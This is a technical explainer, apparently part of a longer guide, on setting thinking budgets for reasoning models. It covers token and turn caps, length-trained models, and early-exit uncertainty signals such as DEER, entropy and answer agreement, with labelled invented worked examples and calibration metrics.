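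The other common step budget is a turn limit for an agent, a model that works in turns, calling a tool such as a search engine and reading the result before it continues. The model usually rereads the whole history each turn, as it did in Wu's revision experiment. If each of five turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model writes 5,000 tokens but also rereads 1,000 before the second turn, 2,000 before the third and so on, for a total of 10,000. With ten turns, it writes 10,000 tokens and rereads 45,000. Reading is usually cheaper than writing, and software can store part of the work, but doubling the turn limit can still more than double the cost. A turn limit can also stop an agent halfway through a task, so it is sensible to reserve the last turn for an answer.

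A path budget gives every question the same number of attempts, followed by a vote. Each attempt still needs its own token cap, because otherwise one looping attempt would delay the vote. Eight attempts capped at B tokens each use at most 8B tokens. If they run in parallel, the wait is roughly as long as the slowest attempt. An attempt that reaches its cap before answering uses all B of its tokens but can't vote, so eight attempts may produce only five votes.

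### Asking for a length in the prompt

Telling the model how long to think would be easier. Verma tried this on grade-school word problems with two Qwen3 models, asking for 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens of thinking and averaging the results over five random seeds.

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
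| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

The request did have some effect, since asking Qwen3-8B for four times as many tokens produced 1.7 times as many. But it did not work as a limit. When asked for 256 tokens, the model went over on 82.5% of problems. Asking for more tokens also had no measurable effect on accuracy, which varied only within the noise between seeds. These problems are easy for both models, so longer thinking had little room to help, and harder problems might show a larger effect.

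The model trained by Muennighoff and colleagues also could not count its tokens reliably, even after training on examples with stated token targets. It kept to the limit only when budget forcing enforced it.

Some services accept the limit as a number in the request instead of a sentence in the prompt, but that number may not limit the model's thinking either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sent the same limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens to four models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. The questions were short business decisions.

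- Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded its ceiling and averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens.
- GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens at every ceiling, because OpenRouter converted the number into an effort level.
- DeepSeek-R1 went over the 1,024 ceiling in 79% of calls, and a Qwen3 thinking model did so in 52%.

An operator who logs only the requested ceiling would put three quite different treatments under one label, so the log also has to include the number of tokens used.

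### Training a model to keep to a length

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, does better than prompting alone. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. To each problem they added "Think for N tokens", with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. In the first stage, which lasted 700 training steps, the reward was

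reward = [correct] − 0.0003 × |N − length|

where [correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer that misses the target by 500 tokens earns 0.85. Suppose N is 2,000 and the model has solved the problem after 500 tokens. Stopping there earns 0.55, and writing 1,500 more tokens earns the full 1. The reward therefore teaches padding, which is what an exact length requires.

A second stage of 120 steps turned the target into a maximum:

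reward = [correct] × clip(0.0003 × (N − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Clip keeps the value between 0 and 1, and the example assumes the same 0.0003 as before. With N at 2,000, a right answer earns 0.95 after 500 tokens, 0.5 after 2,000 and 0.2 after 3,000. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length. The model now earns more by finishing early, as long as its answer is still right.

On mathematics, the average length came within about 3% of the target. This average hides how far individual responses missed, because ones that are too long cancel out ones that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which doesn't let them cancel, was 18%, and longer training cut it to 10%. On general-knowledge questions, the average length missed the target by about 40%.

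Aggarwal and Welleck compared both versions with budget forcing applied to a similar model. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, their versions scored 20 to 25 points higher. A model that has learned to plan for 512 tokens can finish its reasoning, whereas budget forcing often cuts the reasoning off halfway. The exact-length version scored about a point below the same model trained without length control. The maximum-length version matched that model's score and sometimes used half as many tokens as the exact-length version, because it wrote less on easy problems.

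Developers have also used the method to train a larger commercial model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length reward and about 100 with the maximum-length one. The developers used five targets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, instead of a continuous range so that the model would learn faster.

BudgetThinker, the system that Wen and colleagues built, also reminds the model of its budget while it reasons. The software inserts a special control token at each eighth of the budget, so with 2,000 tokens the model gets a reminder every 250. Training has three stages:

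1. The model learns from 41,000 worked solutions with the control tokens added. Each solution's budget is its own length rounded up to the next 50 tokens, so the model sees solutions that end slightly under budget.
2. Reinforcement learning follows, with a budget that starts at 6,000 tokens and shrinks to 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000.
3. A final round mixes all four budgets, so that the model keeps its skill at the longer ones.

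The reward gives 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format and up to 0.15 for length. The length part falls slowly when a response is under budget and 16 times as steeply when it is over budget, reaching zero at 25% over. A response that uses only half its budget loses less than 0.04, so the model has little reason to pad its responses.

After training on the 6,000-token budget alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter version finished within a 2,000-token budget on 47.0% of a set of 500 mathematics problems. The full training raised that share to 79.8% and accuracy from 79.6% to 81.6%. Eight reminders at equal fractions of the budget worked better than a reminder every 50 or 250 tokens, or none. Averaged over all budgets on that set and a set of competition problems, accuracy was 4.2% higher than the original model's. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the trained and original models were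 about equally accurate.

Even after training, one response in five overran the 2,000-token budget, so Wen and colleagues still cut off any trace that reached the limit. Length training makes these cutoffs rarer and less damaging but doesn't replace the cap. Unlike a plain cap, it also requires problems with known answers.

### What speaks for a fixed limit

A cap makes the worst case predictable. With a limit of 4,000 reasoning tokens and 500 answer tokens, a thousand questions cannot use more than 4.5 million output tokens. At a steady 50 tokens per second, no response takes longer than 90 seconds. An adaptive rule can be set to meet an average, but it also needs a cap to guarantee a worst case.

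A cap is also easy to set up. It needs no uncertainty signal or trained monitor, and the operator can choose it from trace lengths alone, without labelled data (questions with correct answers). Most of the work of trying a fixed budget is reading the logs. The cap interrupts each trace at most once, and never if the trace ends by itself, so the model doesn't have to generate repeated provisional answers as it does with a monitor.

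### How fixed limits fail, and what the logs show

The most obvious failure is a response that is cut off before it gives an answer. With a plain hard cap, the logged response is exactly B tokens long, with a stop reason of "length", no end-of-thinking marker and an empty answer. Verma recommends reporting the share of cut-off responses, the cap, the spread of actual lengths and the stopping conditions alongside every accuracy figure.

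Closing the trace makes this harder to see, because every response now has an answer, and a guess from half-finished reasoning looks like any other answer. The log should record whether the model or the software inserted the marker. Comparing accuracy between the two groups gives a first idea of how much the limit reduces accuracy, although the interrupted questions are probably harder to begin with.

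When a tight limit cuts off most responses, the average thinking length mainly reflects the limit, so it is a poor guide to savings. In Mia and Amini's experiments with a 1,024-token limit, 78–100% of the unmodified models' responses were unfinished, and changing how fast the models' memory faded changed the average thinking length by at most 2.4%. At higher limits, the change did save thinking, and the saving grew as the limit rose.

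Loops need a separate check, because raising B only makes them use more tokens. Twist and colleagues took the last 64 characters of each trace, looked for the nearest earlier copy and traced the repetition backwards. They counted the repetition as a loop if it covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. An operator can run the same test on every response that hits the cap, and raise B only if most of them are not looping.

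Padding appears when the budget sets a minimum or an exact length. In the log, trace lengths cluster around the target regardless of the question. Provisional answers stop changing long before the end, and the late text often repeats earlier text. In Wu's tests, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its whole response word for word after the second "Wait" in 86.7% of cases.

The remaining failure comes from using one limit for all questions. B has to be large enough for the solvable question that needs the most tokens, so the model can spend that many on any question, including those it will never solve. When this happens, the log shows a cap far above the typical trace length and a large share of tokens going to a few wrong traces that end at the cap.

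### Choosing B from a list of trace lengths

Suppose an operator runs 20 sample questions with a very high cap of 32,000 tokens and records these invented trace lengths, in order:

300, 400, 400, 500, 600, 700, 800, 900, 1,000, 1,200, 1,400, 1,700, 2,000, 2,400, 3,000, 3,800, 5,000, 7,000, 12,000, 32,000

The last trace is a loop that ran until it hit the cap. Token use under any smaller cap B can be calculated from the trace lengths alone, by averaging the smaller of B and each trace's length. At B = 4,000, sixteen traces finish, using 21,100 tokens in total, and the other four use 4,000 each. The total is 37,100 tokens, or 1,855 per question.

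In his experiments, Wu set the highest cap at a length that fewer than 10% of outputs exceeded. With 20 traces, at most one can be longer than B, so B is 12,000. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

An operator who knows the answers can choose the limit more precisely. If the model got three questions wrong, the ones with traces of 1,700, 7,000 and 32,000 tokens, it scores 85% with full reasoning. The table counts every cut-off trace as wrong.

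| B | Traces cut off | Mean tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 830 | 45% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 1,295 | 60% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1,855 | 75% |
| 8,000 | 2 | 2,455 | 80% |
| 12,000 | 1 | 2,855 | 85% |
| 32,000 | 1 | 3,855 | 85% |

Raising the limit from 12,000 to 32,000 adds 1,000 tokens per question and gains nothing, because all the extra tokens go to the loop. Raising it from 4,000 to 12,000 also adds 1,000 tokens per question, but gains 10 points of accuracy. An operator who would accept 1,000 more tokens per question for a gain of 5 points should choose 12,000, and one who would require 15 points should choose 4,000. The 8,000 limit is never the best choice, however an operator weighs tokens against accuracy, because one of the two questions it still cuts off can be solved, but needs 12,000.

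The accuracy column is too low if the software closes the trace and asks for an answer, because some interrupted questions will still come out right. The question about Allen's age would, even at half its natural length. Forcing a provisional answer at each candidate B on the same recorded traces would measure the actual accuracy. If the 5,000-token question is already right at 4,000 tokens, that cap scores 80% and looks much better.

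Half of these questions finish within 1,300 tokens, but the cap has to be 12,000 to avoid cutting any of them off. At that cap, the loop alone uses 21% of all the tokens. The choice also depends on the last one or two traces in the list, so 20 questions are too few to make it reliably. If one question in twenty is as slow as the 12,000-token one, a sample of 20 will include no such question about 36% of the time. The operator will then set B too low and won't notice until answers are cut off in live use.

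## Read the model's uncertainty

Giving each question its own limit avoids setting one cap for the slowest question, but it requires some evidence of how much reasoning each question needs. An uncertainty signal is meant to provide that evidence as a number.

To choose each token, a model computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that represent the text so far, and then a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An operator who runs an open-weight model can estimate its uncertainty from the probabilities, the hidden states or just the text, either before the reasoning starts or at any point along the trace. Only a test on questions with known answers can show how far to trust these estimates.

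### Predicting from the question alone

The question itself gives the earliest signal of how much effort to use. For the ciphers and keystroke logs in SubTokenTest, knowing the type of task was enough to choose an effort setting. To choose settings for different questions of the same type, the operator needs a more specific signal.

In 2026 Li, Hou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Thinking*, described a system called Sonata that predicts how well separate attempts at a question would agree. A common way to measure agreement is

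agreement = (attempts that give the most common answer) / (all attempts)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven of eight attempts at the question about Allen's age give 109, an agreement of 0.875. On a hard competition problem, the most common answer might appear in only three of eight attempts, an agreement of 0.375. Li and colleagues found that the questions with low agreement are the ones that need extended thinking.

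Making eight full attempts to decide how long to think would take more computation than it could save, so Sonata estimates the agreement instead. Li and colleagues train a small add-on network on a calibration set of questions to predict agreement from the hidden states in the model's last layer, taken after the model has read the question and before it writes anything. The model has to read the question anyway, so the prediction adds less than 0.1% to the computation. Sonata then sets the thinking budget before the first reasoning token.

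In their conference abstract, Li and colleagues report 20–60% fewer thinking tokens at the same accuracy, or up to 2% better accuracy with the same number of tokens. On the website of Apple, where several of them worked, they report 20–80% fewer tokens or up to 5% better accuracy, for a partly different set of models and benchmarks.

Agreement is a convenient target because computing it doesn't require the right answers. But it can be low either because the model needs more tokens or because the question is too hard for it at any length, and a budget based on agreement alone would give extra tokens in both cases. The prediction also can't adjust to how well the reasoning goes. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) treats the choice between thinking and not thinking as a harder version of early exit, which makes sense, since there is no reasoning to examine yet.

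### The probability of a provisional answer

Once the model has begun to reason, a monitor can interrupt it and look at how probable its provisional answer is. The best-known method of this kind is DEER, short for Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning, from Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. It works as follows:

1. The software watches the trace for the word "Wait", which often marks a switch to a new line of thought.
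2. When the word appears, the software replaces it with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a provisional answer.
3. For each token of that answer, the software records the highest probability that the model gave to any token. The confidence C is the mean of these n numbers: C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
4. If C is above a threshold, the software closes the trace and the model writes its response. If not, the software discards the provisional answer and the model continues from where it was.

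The recorded answers about Allen's age illustrate this. The probabilities below are invented, cover only the digits of each answer, and assume each digit is one token. DEER would read the trace at each "Wait", but the seven recorded points serve the same purpose.

| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
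| Invented probability of each digit | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Confidence C | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the monitor stops at 512 tokens and returns 109. With a threshold of 0.90, it stops at 128 tokens and returns 99, which is Allen's age today. A high probability means only that the model would write the same thing again, and the model can give a high probability to an answer that covers only half of the question.

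Each reading uses as many tokens as the provisional answer contains, which was four or five for Allen's age. The five readings up to 512 tokens would use about 25. This assumes that the software can branch off from text it has already processed. Dong and colleagues point out that if it can't, it has to send the question and the reasoning again for each reading, and once more each time the reasoning resumes. For Allen's age, that means nine extra passes and 2,048 re-sent reasoning tokens, four times as many as the model had written. Even if a re-sent token costs only a tenth as much as a written one, re-sending them costs as much as writing about 200 more tokens.

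Yang and colleagues tested DEER on four models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Responses were 30–43% shorter on average than under full reasoning, and mean accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Response time on two of the mathematics sets fell by 43–47%, even though the model paused each time its uncertainty was measured.

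The evidence for the accuracy gains is weaker than the evidence for the savings. The mean accuracy gives a set of 30 competition problems the same weight as a set of 500. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the mean rises by 1.7 points, but that is seven more right answers out of 768 questions, or 0.9 points if every question counts equally. Yang and colleagues also show a case where full reasoning alternated between two results until it ran out of tokens without answering. Some of the gain may therefore come from stopping traces before they hit the cap of 16,384 tokens, rather than from keeping right answers that the model would have abandoned.

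Where the software takes its readings also matters. When it watched for "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the pieces between readings were about 3.5 times as long, so the model had fewer chances to stop on a half-finished thought. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, but the saving shrank from 43% to 31%.

The mean can hide an uncertain token in a long answer. If the model is certain of nine tokens in a ten-token answer and gives the key token a probability of 0.5, C is 0.95, high enough to pass many thresholds. In a 100-token program with one such token, C is 0.995. Yang and colleagues noticed this in programming tasks, where many tokens follow a fixed pattern and have probabilities close to 1. At a threshold of 0.97, DEER still cut the length by 63% on a set of 164 short programs and raised the pass rate by 4.3 points.

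*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* uses the geometric mean instead, the nth root of the product of the n probabilities, according to Papernotes' summary of the version published in 2026. A single low value affects it more, so the answer 112 at 256 tokens gets 0.72, against 0.75 with the ordinary mean. It helps little with long answers, though, since the 100-token program still gets 0.993.

The published version also has a variant for small models, whose confidence depends on how the software phrases the request for an answer. The variant makes the request in four different ways at once and computes

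C = (mean of the four confidences) − (mean distance of the four from their mean)

If the four values are 0.99, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.85, their mean is 0.95 and their average distance from it is 0.05, so C is 0.90 and the model continues. Each reading now takes four provisional answers instead of one. Yang and colleagues report that, across 11 models and 10 benchmarks, DEER shortened reasoning by 19–80% on average and raised accuracy by 0.3–5.0%.

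On Qwen3 models, the probabilities tended to be high even for poor answers, so DEER adds a second condition for these models. After writing the provisional answer, the model must also produce the end-of-thinking marker unprompted, which takes one more token to check. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on 500 mathematics problems, and the marker alone gave higher accuracy than the probability alone.

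*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the model's certainty to decide when it has gathered enough information, and tests this on AIME 2025 with 64 random seeds. The repeated runs help because the set of problems is small.

### Entropy after an inserted end-of-thinking marker

A monitor can also skip the provisional answer and look only at the first token that the model is about to write. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when the probability is concentrated on one token and high when it is spread over many. For probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

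H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the model is about to write the first digit of Allen's age. Early in the trace, it might give "9" and "1" a probability of 0.5 each. Later, it might give "1" a probability of 0.99 and "9" 0.01 (all of these probabilities are invented).

| Distribution | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.693 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 | 0.06 |

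*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a signal. At every blank line in the trace, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker, usually followed by "Final answer:", and computes the entropy of the next token over the whole vocabulary. It then removes the inserted text and the model continues. The model doesn't write out an answer for this, so one reading takes about as much computation as generating one extra token. Even with 8,000 tokens of context, a reading took less than a tenth of a second, while generating a single provisional answer took more than 50 times as long.

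In the examples that Wang and colleagues plot, the entropy starts high, falls, and levels off at about the point where accuracy does. They measured accuracy by sampling 128 answers after each line of reasoning. What they use as the stopping signal is therefore not the entropy itself but how much it still varies. After each reading H, the software updates a running mean M and a running variance V:

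M ← (1 − α) M + α H

V ← (1 − α) V + α (H − M)²

The constant α sets how quickly old readings lose their influence. Wang and colleagues recommend about 0.2, which makes V reflect roughly the last five readings. Reasoning stops when V falls below a threshold.

An invented example shows the resulting delay. Suppose M is 0.50, V is 0.040, and the entropy drops to 0.10 and stays there. The next four values of V are 0.052, 0.055, 0.052 and 0.047. The drop raises the variance, so the monitor waits until the entropy has stayed level for a while. The variance would also be small if a model stopped making progress while its entropy was high but steady, so a stable entropy does not necessarily mean that the model is certain.

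Wang and colleagues compared their entropy signal with fixed limits between 250 and 10,000 tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues compared DEER with full reasoning. Using the entropy signal saved 12–22% of the tokens at equal accuracy on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On MATH-500, it did about as well as a DEER-style confidence score computed from a five-token answer, with a fifth of the computation per reading.

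The savings reported on GPQA Diamond cover only questions that the model could eventually solve. On many of the others, the entropy never settled and the model used all 10,000 tokens.

The entropy can come from a different model than the one that is reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave the trace of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used the small model's entropy to decide when to stop the large one. They also stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model running on their own machine, and saved at least a minute on each of three competition problems. The small model computed each entropy value before the next piece of text arrived. This approach doesn't need Claude's probabilities, but it does need the full trace, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only a summary of the reasoning.

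One token can also provide too little information. The provisional answers 112, 119 and 109 all begin with the same digit. If the model writes each digit as a separate token, the entropy of the first token could already be low at 256 tokens, when the answer was still wrong and changing. For programs, the first token is even less informative, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

*EntroCut* (Yan, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a variant that looks slightly further ahead. At each "Wait", it inserts the marker and "So the final answer is", lets the model write the next few tokens, and averages their entropies. If the average is at or below a threshold, it stops the reasoning and lets the model continue working on the problem in its visible response instead of requiring an immediate answer.

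On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 went from 15,591 tokens per problem to 8,295, and its accuracy fell from 29.2% to 28.8%. The readings took up only 111 of the 8,295 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy, falling from 55.8% to 51.7% as its token use dropped from 12,775 to 9,663.

Letting the model finish its work after the interruption mattered more than using entropy to time the interruption. On AIME 2025, when Yan and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter model answer immediately after the interruption, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 17.2%. When they let it finish but interrupted its reasoning at a fixed length, accuracy fell only to 37.0%, with almost the same token use.

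### Agreement between successive answers

The monitor can also work without probabilities, by asking for a provisional answer several times during reasoning and comparing the results. Liu and Wang (2025) use this comparison to decide when to stop in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*. According to Dong and colleagues, Liu and Wang found that on mathematics benchmarks the answer typically stops changing after about 60% of the reasoning steps.

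With a window of w answers, the signal can be written as

agreement = (answers among the last w that match the newest one) / w

For Allen's age and a window of three, the actual recorded answers give these values:

| Reasoning tokens | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three answers | 99, 99, 112 | 99, 112, 119 | 112, 119, 109 | 119, 109, 109 | 109, 109, 109 |
| Agreement | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

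The agreement signal is the same at 512 tokens, where the answer is first correct, as at 256 and 384, where it is wrong. Agreement must lag behind the answer because the window needs at least two more readings to fill with matches. The invented probabilities for DEER, by contrast, rose at once. Shorter gaps between readings would reduce the lag, but would also make successive answers more likely to agree simply because the model has written little in between.

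Agreement predicts whether the answer will change, which is different from whether it is right. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning Programs with Certaindex* describes its measure as a sign that further computation is unlikely to change the result.

That measure, Certaindex, is part of a system called Dynasor. Dynasor's version for reasoning models asks for provisional answers at intermediate points and ends the reasoning when they stop changing. Its developer, Hao AI Lab, reports 29% fewer tokens over whole benchmarks and up to 81% fewer on single problems, with accuracy matching full reasoning on three sets of mathematics problems.

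*Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) applies the same idea to other ways of using computation, such as voting among several paths or searching through a tree of possible steps. Dynasor can move computing power from questions whose answers have settled to other questions. This cut the computation for batches of questions by up to 50% and let a live service handle up to 3.3 times as many requests.

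A monitor can also sample several provisional answers from the same point in an unfinished trace and count how many different ones appear. Wang and colleagues tested this against their entropy signal. With eight samples, the count was too noisy and stopped the reasoning too early. It worked well only with 16 or more. Sampling 16 answers at each of the seven points in Allen's trace would use more than 500 tokens, about half of what full reasoning used.

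All of these methods need answers that software can compare. This is easy for numbers but harder for programs, because two correct programs may have almost no lines in common. Nguyen and colleagues add that for some tasks a provisional answer is thousands of tokens long, so generating it repeatedly can take more computation than the reasoning it is meant to save.

### Classifiers on hidden states

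Hidden states contain more information than the probabilities computed from them, so researchers have trained small classifiers to read them. *The Zero-Step Thinking* defines one as C = MLP(h), where h is the hidden state at the current point in the trace, MLP is a small neural network, and C is its estimate of whether the provisional answer at that point would be correct. The model already computes h, so running the classifier takes no extra tokens and almost no extra time.

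The cost comes earlier, in training. For each training question, the developers record a full trace and a label at many points along it. A thousand traces with 14 points each give 14,000 examples, although examples from the same trace resemble each other. What the classifier learns depends on the label, and researchers have used at least three:

- The provisional answer at this point is right. This needs the correct answers.
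- The final answer has already appeared. The 2026 system TERMINATOR trains on this label, as Dong and colleagues describe it. It needs only the traces.
- Stopping here would lose the question. Dong and colleagues use this label for a learned rule of their own. It needs the correct answers and the result of full reasoning.

The labels agree only on easy cases. The table shows the first reading at which the model could stop under each label. For simplicity, "appeared" here means that a provisional answer matched the final one. The second and third questions are invented, and the right answer to both is 40.

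| Provisional answers (the last is also final) | Answer is right | Final answer has appeared | Stopping loses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen's age: 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109, 109 | Fifth | Fifth | Fifth |
| Never solved: 35, 52, 52, 52 | Never | Second | First |
| Solved, then abandoned: 40, 40, 52, 52 | First | Third | First |

On questions the model can't solve, a classifier that perfectly recognises right answers would let it reason to the end. One that predicts whether stopping early would lose a right answer would stop at once, because full reasoning gets the question wrong anyway. One that predicts whether the current answer matches the final one would wait until the model reached its final, wrong answer. An operator who mainly wants to save tokens would therefore prefer to predict losses, and one who wants to recover right answers that the model later abandons would prefer to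 predict correctness.

Thought Calibration, a 2025 system, also applies classifiers to hidden states, and uses a statistical method to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set limit. Nguyen and colleagues list other systems that use the attention between tokens or monitor individual neurons associated with the natural end of a trace.

Wang and colleagues concede that a trained classifier that generalises perfectly should beat their entropy signal. But a classifier is specific to the model it was built for, so each new model requires new traces and training. It may also fail on kinds of questions missing from its training data.

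In their main experiments, Dong and colleagues train a logistic classifier as the rule. It computes a weighted sum of features of the provisional answers and their probabilities, then converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. The classifier still needs labelled questions, but it doesn't require access to hidden states or other model internals.

### Confidence stated in words

The simplest way to read a model's uncertainty is to have the model state it. The software can interrupt the trace and ask the model how sure it is, or it can prompt the model at the start to rate its certainty as it reasons. If the rating is 95%, the software stops the reasoning, and if it is 60%, the model continues. This method needs no token probabilities and no training, and it uses a few tokens for the question and the reply.

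The software can ask the model whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, instead of asking for a percentage. *When Is Thinking Enough?* bases its stopping method, DTSR, on this question. Nguyen and colleagues group DTSR with FlashThink as methods that use a short check instead of a complete provisional answer. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the same question to a small model that follows the trace, and reading the probability it gives to "yes".

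The advantage is clearest when answers are long. Suppose a program takes 2,000 tokens to write and the monitor reads the trace at 15 points. Writing the whole program each time would use 30,000 tokens, but asking "is this enough?" each time might use 150 in total.

A model's stated confidence is less closely tied to its answer than a probability is. The training reward that Ghosal and colleagues describe does not encourage accurate ratings. A stated percentage is also coarse. If a model only writes 80%, 90% or 95%, the operator has three thresholds to choose from, whereas DEER's C can take any value.

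### What each signal requires

Reading a signal mid-trace also requires being able to interrupt the trace, or at least to see it as it appears. Customers of a commercial service that hides its reasoning can do neither, so they can't use most of these signals, even those that require only text. The overhead figures in the table apply only if the software can reuse the text it has already processed.

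| Signal | Access needed | Cost of one reading | Labelled data | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the question (Sonata) | Internal states | Under 0.1% of the computation, once per question | Several sampled attempts per training question, no correct answers | Tasks like those in the calibration set, with answers that can be compared |
| Probability of a provisional answer (DEER) | Probabilities | The length of the answer, 4–5 tokens for Allen's age | None | Short answers; the mean hides doubtful tokens in long ones |
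| Entropy after an inserted marker (EAT) | Probabilities, or the full trace and a small second model | About one token | None | Short answers; weak for programs |
| Agreement of successive answers (Dynasor) | Text only | The length of the answer, with several readings needed | None | Answers that software can compare |
| Classifier on hidden states (TERMINATOR, Thought Calibration) | Internal states | Almost nothing | Many labelled traces, with correct answers for most labels | Tasks like those in the training data |
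| Confidence in words (DTSR) | Text only | A few tokens | None | Any task, including long answers |

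## Check what the uncertainty signal predicts

To find out what an uncertainty signal predicts, the operator has to compare it with results on a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face. The operator runs the model on these questions, records the uncertainty score at each reading, and marks each provisional answer right or wrong.

### Calibration and ranking on ten answers

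A signal is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The usual measure sorts the answers into groups with similar scores and averages the mismatch:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right in group − mean score in group|

Ranking ability, which papers call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

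The table shows three invented signals applied to the same ten answers, six of them right. It also gives each signal's Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the signal's score and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower Brier score is better.

| Signal | Scores of the six right answers | Scores of the four wrong answers | Calibration error | Ranking ability | Brier score |
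|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.6 for all | 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.99 for all | 0.95 for all | 0.39 | 1 | 0.36 |

For signal A, four of the five answers scored 0.9 are right, a mismatch of 0.1. Two of the five scored 0.6 are right, a mismatch of 0.2. Each group holds half of the answers, so the error is the average of the two mismatches, 0.15. To measure the ranking, we compare each of the 6 right answers with each of the 4 wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 12 pairs and ties in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or 0.71.

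Signal B is perfectly calibrated but useless to a monitor, because it gives every answer the same score. Signal C gives wrong answers a score of 0.95, but a threshold of 0.97 separates them perfectly from the right answers.

Poor calibration is also much easier to repair. An operator with labelled answers can remap the scores, for example by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. On a question with two options, a constant of 2 turns 0.95 into 0.81 and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Remapping cannot make signal B useful for ranking answers.

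### Confidence measures only the present answer

A signal can do well on both measures and still be a poor guide to when to stop, because that depends on the value of continuing. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two traces, each with a 50% chance of ending in a right answer. Stopping now gains 25 percentage points in the first trace, where the current answer has a 75% chance of being right, and loses 25 points in the second, where that chance is 25%.

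A classifier trained to predict whether the trace will end correctly gives both traces the same score. Changes in that score don't help either, because an accurate forecast already averages over everything the model might do next, so its expected change is zero whether further reasoning helps or hurts. DEER and most of the other signals estimate the chance of being correct if the model stops now (75% or 25%), but not the chance if it continues (50%).

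This gives four kinds of question. The invented numbers below are for 100 questions that the model has reasoned about for a while and could continue reasoning about for 3,000 more tokens each.

| Case | Questions | Score | Right if stopped now | Right after 3,000 more tokens | Value of continuing | "Think more when unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 54 | 0.9 | 54 | 54 | 0 | Stops, correctly |
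| Unsure and solvable | 20 | 0.3 | 10 | 18 | +40 points | Continues, correctly |
| Unsure and hopeless | 20 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Continues and wastes 60,000 tokens |
| Confident and wrong | 6 | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | +50 points | Stops and loses 3 questions |

The signal passes both tests. Of the 60 answers scored 0.9, 54 are right, and of the 40 scored 0.3, 12 are right, so the calibration error is zero. Its ranking ability is 0.82. But the rule "think more when unsure" works only in the first two cases.

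| Rule | Right answers | Extra tokens | Extra tokens per answer gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on every question | 66 | 0 | – |
| Continue when the score is below 0.5 | 74 | 120,000 | 15,000 |
| Continue only where the value is positive | 77 | 78,000 | 7,100 |
| Continue on every question | 77 | 300,000 | 27,300 |

The operator can't use the score to tell the six confident mistakes from the 54 right answers. To correct three of the mistakes, the operator would have to continue on all 60 questions, using 60,000 tokens per answer gained. The early wrong answer of 99 for Allen's age is an example of a confident mistake.

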